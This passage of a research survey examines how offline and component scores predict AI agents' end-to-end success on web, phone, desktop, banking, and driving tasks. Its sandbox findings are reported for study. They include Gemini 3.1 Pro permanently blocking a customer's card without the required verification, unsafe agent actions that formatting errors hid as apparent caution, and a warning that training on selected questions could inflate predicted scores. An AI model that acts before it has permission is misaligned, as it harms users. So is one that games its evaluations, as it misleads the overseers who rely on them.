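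Researchers have adapted this idea to programming agents. Lauffer and colleagues let a weaker model start fixing a bug, then switched to a stronger one at a random point within the first 30 turns. In one run, the weaker model spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the stronger model took over, found it and fixed it. Models trained on the stronger model's part of the successful runs scored 13% to 14% higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, than models trained on runs the stronger model did alone.

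In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) alternated between the two models turn by turn. Their 4-billion-parameter agent solved 27.3% of the same benchmark and their 8-billion-parameter agent solved 29.8%, which were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best alternative method. That alternative also trained on situations the weaker model had reached, so these gains do not measure the benefit of training on them. The comparison by Lauffer and colleagues comes closer to measuring that benefit.

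Later work by Foster and colleagues showed that the number of demonstrations a program needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. Their most favorable result requires a fixed total payoff, an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, a program that can represent the expert's behavior and uses the same rule at every step, and a training method that penalizes the program for giving the expert's action a low probability. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the program fell no further behind the expert on longer tasks. However, the theoretical result concerns training and does not tighten the conversion from a measured step error to a loss on the whole task. Foster and colleagues confirm that this conversion cannot be improved in general.

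Errors can grow much faster under other assumptions. If the recorded expert sometimes acts wrongly at random, the penalty for learning only from recordings can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, according to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026). *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can compound as fast as 2^T under a standard limit on the training error. All these results describe the worst case, and errors may grow much more slowly in an actual task.

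### The GUI-Libra theorem

The classical bounds count any departure from the expert's action as a mistake. On a website, several actions are often valid, as with the two "Italian" buttons in the booking example. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), who train agents to operate phones and websites, proved a bound in *GUI-Libra* that allows for this:

Success rate ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

- H is the number of steps, written T above.
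- M is the step match rate.
- η (eta) is the average chance, in the tested situations, that the agent chooses a valid action other than the recorded one.
- C is the largest factor by which any situation is more common when the agent acts than in the test data.

The proof starts with the tested situations, where the agent chooses an invalid action with probability 1 − M − η. In the situations it meets during a run, that probability is at most C times as high. The chance of any invalid action over H steps is therefore at most HC(1 − M − η), and a run with no invalid actions succeeds.

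Suppose an agent attempts ten-step tasks, matches 90% of recorded steps and makes a valid but uncredited choice in another 8%. Only 2% of its choices are invalid. The first three rows of the table show what the theorem guarantees for this agent, and the others vary M and η:

| Step match rate (M) | Uncredited valid actions (η) | Mismatch (C) | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 1 | 80% |
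| 90% | 8% | 3 | 40% |
| 90% | 8% | 5 | None |
| 90% | 0% | 1 | None |
| 80% | 18% | 1 | 80% |

Yang and colleagues define C by comparing the agent's situations at each step with the recordings as a whole. By that definition, C would be 10 even for an agent that copied a ten-step demonstration perfectly, because the agent is always on the search page at step 5, while that page makes up only a tenth of the recorded steps. Their proof also works if C compares averages over the whole task, and the table uses this version.

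These percentages are lower bounds, so an agent with a C of 5 might still complete every task. The theorem assumes that any invalid action makes the task fail, although agents can recover from some of them. It also applies the worst mismatch to every situation, although that mismatch may come from one rare page. An evaluator cannot calculate the guarantee from a recorded test, because measuring C requires letting the agent act, and measuring η requires somebody to judge actions that the recording does not contain.

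The theorem also rests on assumptions that real tasks can violate:

- *Every failed run contains an invalid action.* An agent could instead keep opening and closing menus, each time for a defensible reason, until it runs out of steps.
- *The test data include every situation the agent can reach.* A pop-up that appears only on the live site violates this condition, and then the theorem guarantees nothing.
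- *The recorded action is always valid.* Yang and colleagues found wrong action types or screen positions in about 20% of AndroidControl, a widely used set of phone recordings, and filtered their test sample to remove such errors.

### Errors in both directions

A large C makes an offline score too high, because the agent may do well on the pages the demonstrator visited but spend much of its time on others, where it is weaker. A large η makes the score too low, because the test marks valid actions as wrong. Both can occur together, because an agent that takes a valid alternative route may reach pages that are rare in the recordings.

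The argument behind the T²e bound does not need C, because an agent that has matched every recorded action so far is still on the demonstrator's path. But the argument counts valid alternatives to the recorded actions as potential failures, so for the agent with a 90% match rate, it allows a failure rate of up to 10 × 10%, or 100%. Counting those alternatives as correct improves the guarantee only if the agent can also handle the pages they lead to.

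Uncredited actions can reverse the ranking of two agents. Yang and colleagues give an example with a single decision, so there is no distribution shift. Two of the three actions are valid, but the recording contains only one of them. One agent chooses the recorded action 20% of the time, the other valid action 70% and the invalid action 10%. A second agent chooses them 40%, 10% and 50% of the time. The second agent has the higher offline score, 40% against 20%, but it succeeds only 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the first. If η were the same for both agents, their scores would be too low by the same amount and the ranking would be correct.

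### Whether offline scores tracked success in practice

Yang and colleagues also tested how well the two kinds of score agree. They saved copies of agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters at intervals during training. For each copy, they measured the step match rate on phone recordings and the success rate in AndroidWorld, a sandbox test that runs real apps on simulated phones. Across all copies, the correlation between the two rates was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

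The correlation was stronger when training used KL regularization, a penalty that keeps an agent's choices close to those of an earlier version trained on demonstrations. It was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it, and the rank correlations were 0.83 and 0.53. This fits the theory, since an agent that stays close to the demonstrations has less opportunity to reach new situations (which raises C) or switch between valid actions (which changes η).

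The theory does not predict how strong the effect should be. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far C can rise, but it is very loose. For a ten-step task where the rarest tested situation made up 0.1% of the data, a KL divergence of 0.01 from the earlier version would allow C to rise by about 1,400. The correlations also come from successive copies of a few agents. These copies resemble one another, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independently trained agents would.

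Even when step matching correlates well with task success, it is a poor guide to the success rate itself. The largest finished agent, with 8 billion parameters, matched 64% of recorded phone steps and completed 43% of AndroidWorld tasks. If every mismatch made the task fail, a 64% step match rate would yield 11% success on five-step tasks and 1% on ten-step tasks. The comparison is rough because the recordings and AndroidWorld contain different tasks, but it suggests that many mismatches were either valid actions or errors that the agent could repair.

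Offline scores can also hide a large drop in end-to-end success. When the researchers trained and ran the 3-billion-parameter agent without written reasoning, its success rate in AndroidWorld fell by about half, from 25% to 12%. Its step match rate fell only from 56% to 49% on phone recordings, and rose slightly on web recordings, from 42.7% to 43.4%. An evaluator who looked only at the web recordings would have concluded that written reasoning made no difference.

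Research on robots suggests other reasons why similar offline errors can have different consequences. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows mathematically that the controller that turns a robot's chosen positions into movement can amplify errors more or less depending on its settings, so the setting with the lowest offline error may not be the most reliable. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) cites earlier findings that small fluctuations in training error can cause large swings in performance.

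### What compounding errors leave unexplained

Robots that learn by imitation often plan a series of movements and carry out several of them before they look at the scene again. This tends to improve their success rate, even though looking more often should help them correct errors. The usual explanation is that errors compound less when the robot makes fewer decisions.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. In one task, a simulated robot had to screw a leg onto a table while seeing only the two most recent camera images. The researchers wrote two demonstration programs, one that based its movements only on the current and previous state of the scene, and another that also used hidden information, such as how long it had paused. Robots that imitated the first program did best when they looked again after every movement,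 while robots that imitated the second program or a person did best when they made several movements before looking again. The researchers found the same contrast between people and demonstrators without hidden information in three other simulated tasks.

The failures help explain the difference. Some robots kept aligning the table leg without inserting it. Each movement resembled something in the demonstrations, but the two images available to the robot did not show how long it had been aligning the leg. Such a run can fail even if no action looks invalid on its own, contrary to the first assumption of the GUI-Libra theorem.

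Compounding errors still played a part. With only 100 demonstrations, even robots that imitated the program without hidden information did best when they made four movements before looking again. With 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, adding more data had only a small effect on the best number of movements between looks. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, each with 40 corrections that started from the robot's own failures, fixed errors such as missed insertions but barely changed how often the robot should look. A longer memory had a much larger effect. With 16 or 20 images instead of two, robots that imitated people did best when they looked again after every one or two movements.

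Zeng and colleagues conclude that compounding errors matter, but less than the demonstrator's hidden information. They compared the two causes directly in only one task, and measured the best interval between observations, not the share of failures each cause produced. In an earlier experiment, carrying out several movements between observations helped even when the demonstrator had no hidden information. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the robot had too little training data, or that the demonstrator's low success rate distorted the results.

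Looking again does not guarantee recovery either. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports that when researchers introduced small errors into robots' movements, the errors commonly grew while the robot carried out its existing plan. Making a new plan often stopped the growth but rarely shrank the errors. The study concludes that standard imitation training does not reliably teach robots to recover, and that they should practice on deviations from the demonstrated path. Language models learn from much broader data and may recover more often.

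## How well component scores predict agent results across models

The theory of compounding errors does not determine how well a particular component test predicts success on whole tasks. Researchers can measure this by giving a group of models both the component test and the whole tasks, then checking whether models with higher component scores also complete more tasks. They usually report the result as a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

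Each model counts as a single data point, so the samples are small. With five models, the rank correlation is statistically significant by the usual standard (p below 0.05) only if component scores and agent results rank the models in the same order. With six, the correlation must reach about 0.89.

### Fifteen models in a simulated bank

The most detailed comparison is *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026), in which Guo, Xu and colleagues scored 15 models from eight developers on seven components, mostly using existing tests. The components were understanding instructions over a long conversation, finding relevant passages in a long text, factual knowledge, combining information from long documents, scientific reasoning, following exact rules about an answer's form, and judging how likely one's own answer is to be right.

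The same models then worked as customer service agents for a simulated bank in the benchmark τ²-Bench. Each model attempted 96 or 97 tasks, in which it had to help a simulated customer while following the bank's rules. An AI annotator read the record of each run and scored seven operations as failed, partly successful or successful. It was not given the model's name or the final result.

Guo and colleagues tested how well the component scores predict agent results by fitting a linear formula to the models of seven developers and using it to predict the results of the eighth developer's models. They repeated this for every developer, then compared the formula's squared errors with those from guessing the average result of the other developers' models. If the formula's total squared error is 38% smaller, it explains 38% of the variation.

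| Operation | What the agent has to do | Variation explained by component scores |
|---|---|---|
| Action selection | Choose a suitable, authorized action with the right inputs | 44% |
| Planning | Take steps in an order that respects the task's constraints | 41% |
| State tracking | Take in new information and tool results | 36% |
| Goal interpretation | Keep to the customer's goal and conditions | 29% |
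| Progress monitoring | Know what is done, pending, failed or blocked | 26% |
| Recovery | Correct an earlier error and keep it corrected | 18% |
| Termination | Continue, stop or hand over at the right time | 15% |

Recovery and termination were the hardest operations to predict, and they rarely arise when a model answers one question at a time. The formula ranked models poorly on each of the seven operations, with rank correlations between predicted and actual scores ranging from 0.10 to 0.32.

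Component scores explained 38% of the variation in whole-task reward, and adding the operation scores raised this to 73%. Always guessing the average reward gave a typical error of 8.5 points out of 100. Using component scores reduced the error to 6.9 points, and using both sets of scores reduced it to 4.6.

The operation scores come from the same runs as the rewards, so the rise from 38% to 73% does not mean that they can forecast success. A model that ends a task in the wrong state will tend to lose points on both termination and reward. An evaluator who has the runs also has the rewards, so the operation scores are mainly useful for finding out where a model went wrong. The study covers only banking, and no independent human annotators checked the AI's scores.

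Guo and colleagues tested whether single operations affect the outcome. They restored 38 saved mid-task situations, corrected or corrupted one detail, and let the model continue. The average reward did not change in 12 of the 17 groups of cases. One correction to a tool's name led to success, but not when the researchers repeated the run.

The 38% also depends heavily on how the formula was fitted. The formula includes a penalty that keeps its weights small, and Guo and colleagues set its strength after comparing results for all 15 models. When they chose it using only the models in the training group, the error rose from 6.9 to 7.8 points, close to the 8.5 from guessing the average. For the models' overall operation scores, the stricter procedure gave an error of 8.0 points, worse than the 5.9 from guessing the average.

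One unusual model, MiniMax M3, also accounted for much of the apparent predictive success. It had the lowest overall operation score and the lowest task understanding score, at 27 compared with 54 for the next-lowest model. Component scores explained 37% of the variation in overall operation scores in the main analysis, but only 13% after leaving out the prediction for MiniMax M3.

The formula overestimated some models and underestimated others. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest predicted operation score of all 15 models, at 68.5, but its actual score was 54.8, the second-lowest. All three Claude models scored 5 to 8 points higher than predicted. When the researchers divided the tasks into two sets and repeated the analysis on each, the gaps in one set had a rank correlation of 0.80 with those in the other, which suggests they were not just noise.

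A further experiment suggests what the component tests missed. Guo and colleagues restarted three models from identical points in 18 tasks, some of which they had already examined. In one task, a customer's card had been stolen. Gemini 3.1 Pro permanently blocked the card without the required verification in all three attempts, and again in all three attempts after it was told to check the requirements first. GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 did not make this mistake. None of the seven component tests lets a model act before it has permission.

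A higher component score can accompany worse agent performance. Models that better followed rules about the form of an answer tended to be worse at recovery (correlation −0.75). The correlation weakened to −0.42 without Anthropic's models, two of which had the highest recovery scores and the lowest scores for following such rules.

### Predicting agent scores from 100 questions

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) obtained better predictions by choosing questions specifically to predict agent scores. It used results for 14 models on about 44,000 questions from 19 tests of single abilities, such as reasoning, planning and reading images. It also used the models' scores on four agent benchmarks: GAIA, which asks questions that require web research and tools; SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Multimodal, whose software issues include images; and SWT-bench, in which the agent writes tests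 that expose a bug.

PACE works as follows for each benchmark:

1. Set one model aside and use the other 13 for the next three steps.
2. For each question, measure how closely the models' results on it follow their ranking on the agent benchmark. Put the questions with the strongest relation on one list.
3. Make a second list that also favors questions that capture the main patterns in which models answer which questions correctly.
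4. For each list, fit a formula that converts a model's answers into an agent score, and combine the two predictions. The lists contain 100 questions in total.
5. Predict the score of the model set aside, then repeat the procedure for each of the other models.

Step 2 counts negative relations too, so PACE can select a question that better agents tend to get wrong.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
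|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The questions cost less than a hundredth as much to run as the full agent tests. Running all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, cost about $600.

A method can have a small average error and still rank models poorly. PACE had its smallest error on SWE-bench Verified, where its ranking was weakest. Song and colleagues also tested a standard regression method for comparison. On the same benchmark, it could barely rank the models (0.15), yet its average error was only 2.8 points. This is probably because the models' scores were close together, so even a poor method could not be far off.

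With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the agent ranking by chance and may not predict results for new models. For example, the comparison method's average error over the four benchmarks was 0.5 points on the models used to fit it and 5.7 on new ones. PACE's error rose much less, from 2.9 to 3.8 points.

PACE's test was also easier than the test of the formula for the banking tasks. It set aside one model at a time rather than all the models from one developer, so for 11 of the 14 models, the other 13 included at least one from the same developer. For example, PACE could use Claude Opus 4.5 to predict Claude Opus 4.6. Its errors might be larger for a model from a new developer. Song and colleagues warn that errors may also be larger for models with a different design or training method, and they recommend updating the calibration group regularly.

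The selected questions need not test the skills that the agent uses. Of the 100 questions selected for SWE-bench Verified, 63 were visual puzzles or questions about images of web pages, although the benchmark consists of text-only programming tasks. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already answer the programming questions, so those questions did little to distinguish between models. The visual questions may reflect some general difference between stronger and weaker models. Song and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on the visual questions could raise its predicted score without improving its programming.

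Even a perfect prediction of these benchmark scores would not show how the agents perform in deployment. The formula is fitted to results on a fixed set of tasks with one harness, OpenHands. If those results overstate what the agents can do in a company's codebase, the predictions will too. They could also understate it, for example if the company uses a better harness. Developers can use PACE to decide which models are worth a full agent test, but it includes no data on what happens after release.

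### Desktop and phone agents

Tests on recorded steps are closer to the agent's work than general questions are. *OpenCUA* compares scores on its offline test, built from 100 recorded tasks on Windows and macOS, with success in OSWorld-Verified, a sandbox test of several hundred desktop tasks. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the average step match rate on five sets of phone recordings with success in the AndroidWorld sandbox.

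| Model | Recorded steps correct | Sandbox tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| **Desktop (OSWorld-Verified, 15-step limit)** | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |
| **Phone (AndroidWorld)** | | |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 47.6% |
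| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 67.0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 65.9% |

*OpenCUA* describes the relation between step score and completion rate on desktop tasks as a power law, in which a given percentage increase in the step score multiplies the completion rate by a fixed factor. The formula p^n has the same form, with the number of steps as the exponent. For the five models in the table, the best-fitting exponent is about 13, so a model with a 10% higher step score completes more than three times as many tasks.

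Five models are too few to establish a law relating step scores to task completion, and these five fall into two groups. The general-purpose Qwen models complete less than 5% of tasks, while the three specialized agents complete between 24% and 30%. Most of the relation comes from the difference between these groups. Among the specialized agents, step scores span six points and completion rates span less than six, and OpenAI CUA and OpenCUA-7B rank in opposite order on the two measures.

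That reversal could be due to chance, because OpenCUA-7B completed 26.2% of tasks in the best of its three runs. But OpenAI CUA's lead grew from 1.7 to 4.8 points when the step limit rose from 15 to 100. One possible reason is that OpenAI CUA ended the recorded tasks at the right moment 80% of the time, compared with 44% for OpenCUA-7B. Ending the task accounts for less than a tenth of the recorded steps, so OpenCUA-7B's weakness there has little effect on its average step score. The OpenCUA models also trained on demonstrations from the same collection as the offline test, which probably raised their offline scores.

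On phones, the rank correlation was 0.66, and the two tests ranked 4 of the 15 pairs of models in opposite orders. Two of these reversals hardly matter because they are among the three best agents, which completed almost the same share of tasks. The other two involve Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. It had the lowest step match rate of the six models but completed four times as many tasks as Qwen2.5-VL-3B and slightly more than Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model twice its size.

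Qu and colleagues found that when Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking wrote out its reasoning before acting, its step match rates often failed to improve and sometimes fell. Yang and colleagues likewise found that written reasoning mattered much more for success in AndroidWorld than for step match rates. Recorded tests may therefore understate the value of reasoning that helps an agent keep track of a task or recover from mistakes.

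Qu and colleagues also tried a test that is partway between a recording and a real task. Where the model matches the recording, its history keeps its own reasoning and actions instead of the recorded ones, but the next screen still comes from the recording. The rank correlation with AndroidWorld rose from 0.66 to 0.77. However, only one pair of models changed places in the ranking, and neither correlation is statistically significant with six models.

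### Self-driving cars

Researchers working on self-driving cars have been comparing the two kinds of test for longer. In an offline test, which they call "open-loop", the system only plans a route from recorded sensor data. In a "closed-loop" test, the system controls the car. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed-loop tests take place in simulators because testing on roads is expensive.

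Older open-loop tests measured the distance between the planned route and the one a human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares these distances with simulator driving scores for seven systems. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the figures it lists give −0.14. If smaller distances reliably went with better driving, the correlation would be close to −1. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-lowest driving score.

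NAVSIM, a newer open-loop test, estimates what would happen if the car followed its plan for four seconds while the surrounding traffic moved as it did in the recording. Its score is the product of a score for avoiding collisions, a score for staying on the drivable area, and a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM scores with published results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short simulated routes where other vehicles react to the car. Bench2Drive multiplies the share of the route the car completes by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

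For the eight systems with results on both tests, the rank correlation was 0.90 (p = 0.002), and only 3 of the 28 pairs of systems changed order between the tests. NAVSIM's advantage over the older measure suggests that the content of an offline test greatly affects how well it predicts agent results, even when the system's actions don't affect the inputs it receives.

Progress was the best single predictor of how well a system drove in the simulator, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Avoiding collisions, the component that seems most important for safety, had a correlation of 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so it could hardly distinguish them.

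Two of the three reversals involve SafeDrive, which had the highest scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. It ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overcautious driving, which leads to slowness penalties and timeouts. That explanation is doubtful because the version of the Bench2Drive rules they used reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, and SafeDrive had a higher progress score than both systems that moved ahead of it in the ranking. Other possible causes are small errors that build up along the route and vehicles that react to the car, neither of which NAVSIM includes.

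The eight systems also differ in their sensors, training data and size, and scores from repeated Bench2Drive runs of the same system can vary by about five points. Comparing models within one family avoids some of these differences. Wang and colleagues cite research by the self-driving company Waymo, which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a power law as data and computing power increased for one type of model. The relation did not hold across different types. Wang and colleagues do not report how many models Waymo tested.

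A likely reason is that models in one family share many strengths and weaknesses. They tend to choose similar valid alternatives to the recorded actions and to face a similar distribution shift, so their offline scores are wrong by similar amounts. This would make an offline test more useful to a developer comparing versions of its own model than to a customer comparing products from different companies.

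Closed-loop tests also have errors, and can understate how well a system would drive on a real road. In the simulator built by Yu and colleagues, the tested car responds to the traffic, but the other vehicles follow paths recorded at 15 real intersections and do not respond to the car. If the car brakes where the original driver did not, the vehicle behind may hit it, even though a human driver would have stopped. Yu and colleagues accepted this limitation because existing models of reactive traffic can behave unstably at busy intersections.

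### Rank, level and forecast

| Offline scores | End-to-end test | Models | Rank correlation | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven component scores | Simulated banking | 15 | 0.42 | Not reported |
| 100 selected questions (PACE) | Four agent benchmarks | 14 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 10% to 21% |
| Recorded desktop steps | OSWorld-Verified | 5 | 0.90 | 1 of 10 |
| Recorded phone steps | AndroidWorld | 6 | 0.66 | 4 of 15 |
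| NAVSIM | Bench2Drive | 8 | 0.90 | 3 of 28 |

The first two rows compare predicted scores with actual ones for models that the researchers had set aside. The other rows compare the two tests directly.

PACE and NAVSIM provide the best evidence that offline tests can rank models. The desktop and phone results also suggest this, but they cover too few models to establish it. The seven component scores only weakly predicted how the banking agents ranked. Offline rankings are least reliable for models of similar ability, which are often the ones a customer has to choose between. They can also miss a large difference, as they did with Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking.

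None of these studies supports reading an offline score as a success rate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 67% of recorded desktop steps right and completed 4% of tasks, while GUI-Owl-7B matched 65% of recorded phone steps and completed 66% of tasks. Similar step scores can greatly overstate success on one pair of tests and slightly understate it on another. The eight driving systems scored between 83 and 94 on NAVSIM but completed only 16% to 70% of Bench2Drive routes without a violation. PACE does estimate the level of success, but only because it learns from models whose agent scores are already known. Measuring how much an offline score overstates success would require matched runs on the same tasks, but these comparisons use different tasks for the two tests.

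Every end-to-end result in the table comes from a sandbox or a simulator, not from deployment. PACE comes closest to forecasting success in deployment because it predicts the scores of unseen models, but the tasks and the harness stay the same. To forecast performance at a real bank, researchers would need component scores for several models and records of how often each model resolved actual customers' requests.

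## The same tasks tested offline, in a sandbox and live

Several research groups have tested the same agents on the same tasks in two settings. An early comparison found that offline scoring can make agents look much worse than they are.

### Recorded pages and live websites

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested four web agents on 90 tasks from Mind2Web, both on the recorded pages and on the live websites, where a person judged whether the agent had completed each task. The tasks were the same in both tests, except that the researchers updated some dates and replaced tasks that website changes had made impossible.

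One agent used FLAN-T5-XL, a small language model trained on Mind2Web demonstrations. Another used GPT-4, which had no such training and was given only the text of each page. The other two were versions of SeeAct, which uses GPT-4V, a model that can also read screenshots. In one version, the model picks the button or box to use from a list, and in the other, a person finds the item the model describes.

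| Agent | Live | Offline, every step must match | Offline, one mismatch allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 8.9% | 4.4% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4 | 13.3% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| SeeAct | 37.8% | 3.3% | 12.2% |
| SeeAct with human help | 51.1% | 13.3% | 27.8% |

All four agents did better live than under the strict offline score. SeeAct without human help matched every recorded step in 3 of the 90 tasks but completed 34 of them on live websites. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to tasks that can be completed in several ways, only one of which is recorded. Agents can also correct their own mistakes on a live site. In one example, GPT-4V identified an incorrectly formatted phone number and proposed a correction.

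These results disprove the claim that offline scores always overstate success, but they don't support the claim that offline scores always understate it. FLAN-T5-XL completed 9% of the live tasks. Its strict offline score was half that, its score with one mismatch allowed was almost three times as high, and its step match rate on Mind2Web's three test sets was between 39% and 54%. The offline test therefore overstated or understated this agent's success depending on the scoring method.

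The offline test also ranked the agents incorrectly. GPT-4 matched only 27% to 32% of recorded steps, far fewer than FLAN-T5-XL, but it completed 12 live tasks to FLAN-T5-XL's 8. A difference of four tasks could be due to chance, but the comparison with SeeAct is more convincing. SeeAct without human help also matched a smaller share of steps than FLAN-T5-XL on all three test sets, yet it completed more than four times as many live tasks. A likely reason is that FLAN-T5-XL was trained on demonstrations from the same collection, so it was better at reproducing the demonstrators' choices than at finding other ways to complete a task.

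*WebCanvas* reports a similar reversal on 40 Mind2Web tasks. MindAct, an agent trained on the recordings, matched 44% of the recorded steps, compared with 28% for GPT-4 and 16% for GPT-3.5. On the strict offline score, MindAct passed 4 tasks, GPT-4 passed 2 and GPT-3.5 passed 1. On live websites, MindAct completed 3 tasks, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 completed 4 each. A one-task difference is too small to rank the agents, but MindAct also reached fewer of the intermediate states that the live test checked: 26%, compared with 41% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5.

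In this comparison, the scoring changed along with the setting, from whether the agent's actions matched the demonstrated ones to whether it reached the required states. The websites had also changed since the demonstrations were recorded. Of 780 Mind2Web tasks that the researchers examined about a year after the dataset's release, 96 (12%) were no longer possible. MindAct may therefore have done worse live partly because it had learned from outdated pages, a problem users would also face.

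### Saved pages and the live web

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared live web access with saved web pages, keeping the models, harness and tasks the same. The tasks came from the web search part of BFCL and the research part of MultiAgentBench. The researchers call the version with saved pages "offline", but it is a sandbox test in the sense used here, because the agent's searches still determine what it reads next.

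| Benchmark | Model | Live web | Saved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

Scores were higher with saved pages than on the live web in all four comparisons. Zhu and colleagues read the records of the runs and found three causes. Some pages that contained the answers had disappeared from the live web. Some websites blocked automated visitors and returned empty or garbled text. Search tools also sometimes returned so many advertisements and menus that the agent reached its limit on how much text it could process.

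The amount of text processed fits the third explanation for some models. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 4.3 steps in both settings but processed about 127,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task on the live web and 17,000 with saved pages. GPT-4o mini had the largest gain of the four models, but it processed slightly more text with saved pages than on the live web, so less text cannot explain its improvement.

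Zhu and colleagues warn against treating the differences as the causal effect of an unstable web. They built the saved collection from the benchmarks' official reference sources and checked the pages by hand. An agent searching this collection has fewer irrelevant pages to sort through and reads cleaner text. Part of the gain may therefore come from an easier search, and that part would remain even if every live page loaded correctly.

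The researchers also argue that some failures on the live web come from the environment or the tools and reveal little about the model. Live scores may therefore be too low for comparing models. But a user whose agent has to read the live web won't get an answer from a blocked page, whatever the cause, so for that user the scores on saved pages are too high.

The difference between live-web and saved-page scores varies by model and benchmark, so no fixed correction can convert one into the other. On BFCL, switching from the live web to saved pages cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over Qwen3-30B-A3B from 47 points to 20. On MultiAgentBench, the same switch increased GPT-4o mini's lead over Llama 3.1 70B from 4 points to 35. The same model led in both settings on each benchmark, but someone deciding whether it was worth a higher price would have reached different conclusions from the live and saved-page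 scores.

### The same model in another harness

Zhu and colleagues also moved several benchmarks into a common harness. They kept each benchmark's tasks and success criteria but replaced its instructions, action format and rules for running the agent. They then compared the results with the benchmarks' published scores for the same models.

| Benchmark and task | Model | Original harness | Common harness |
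|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, databases | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| AgentBench, web shopping | Llama 2 70B | 5.6% | 54.9% |
| MultiAgentBench, bargaining | Llama 3.1 70B | 72.1% | 38.4% |
| τ²-bench, retail service | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| τ-bench, retail service | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench, retail service | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |

The common harness raised some scores and lowered others, and on the retail tasks of τ-bench it reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the database tasks, the original harness required the model to write its actions as text in a particular format, which GPT-3.5 Turbo often got wrong. A structured tool-calling interface removed many of these failures. In the retail tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to produce short tool calls that the common harness could run, while GPT-4o's longer outputs sometimes delayed a call or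 didn't fit the format. These explanations come from reading a selection of runs. The original scores are published figures, so other conditions, such as the exact model version, may also have differed.

Changing the harness can affect scores more than changing the environment. On the MultiAgentBench research tasks, Llama 3.1 70B scored 81% in the original harness and 26% in the common one with live web access, and GPT-4o mini fell from 84% to 31%. Both drops are larger than the score differences between live and saved pages. On BFCL, however, scores rose in the common harness with live access, by 2 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

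A poor harness can also hide dangerous behavior. On Agent-SafetyBench, which measures how often agents behave safely, switching to the common harness lowered the share of safe interactions from 31% to 21% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 37% to 23% for Qwen2.5 72B. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the common harness ran more of the models' actions, including unsafe ones that formatting errors had previously stopped. An evaluator could have mistaken those failed actions for caution.

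### Network errors and deceptive pop-ups

Evaluators can also add one fault at a time to an existing test, rather than compare a clean copy of a website with the live original. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) does this with a program that intercepts traffic between the agent and the website and changes selected pages. The website, the agent and the task stay the same, but the agent may receive an error message instead of a page.

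The researchers tested agents that used GPT-4o on WebArena and REAL, two benchmarks that use copies of websites, and on WebVoyager, which uses live ones. They simulated network errors by delaying a page for ten seconds and then showing an error page. They simulated server errors by showing the message a website sends when something fails on its own computers. In both cases, a person would probably reload the page.

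| Benchmark | No added fault | Network error | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
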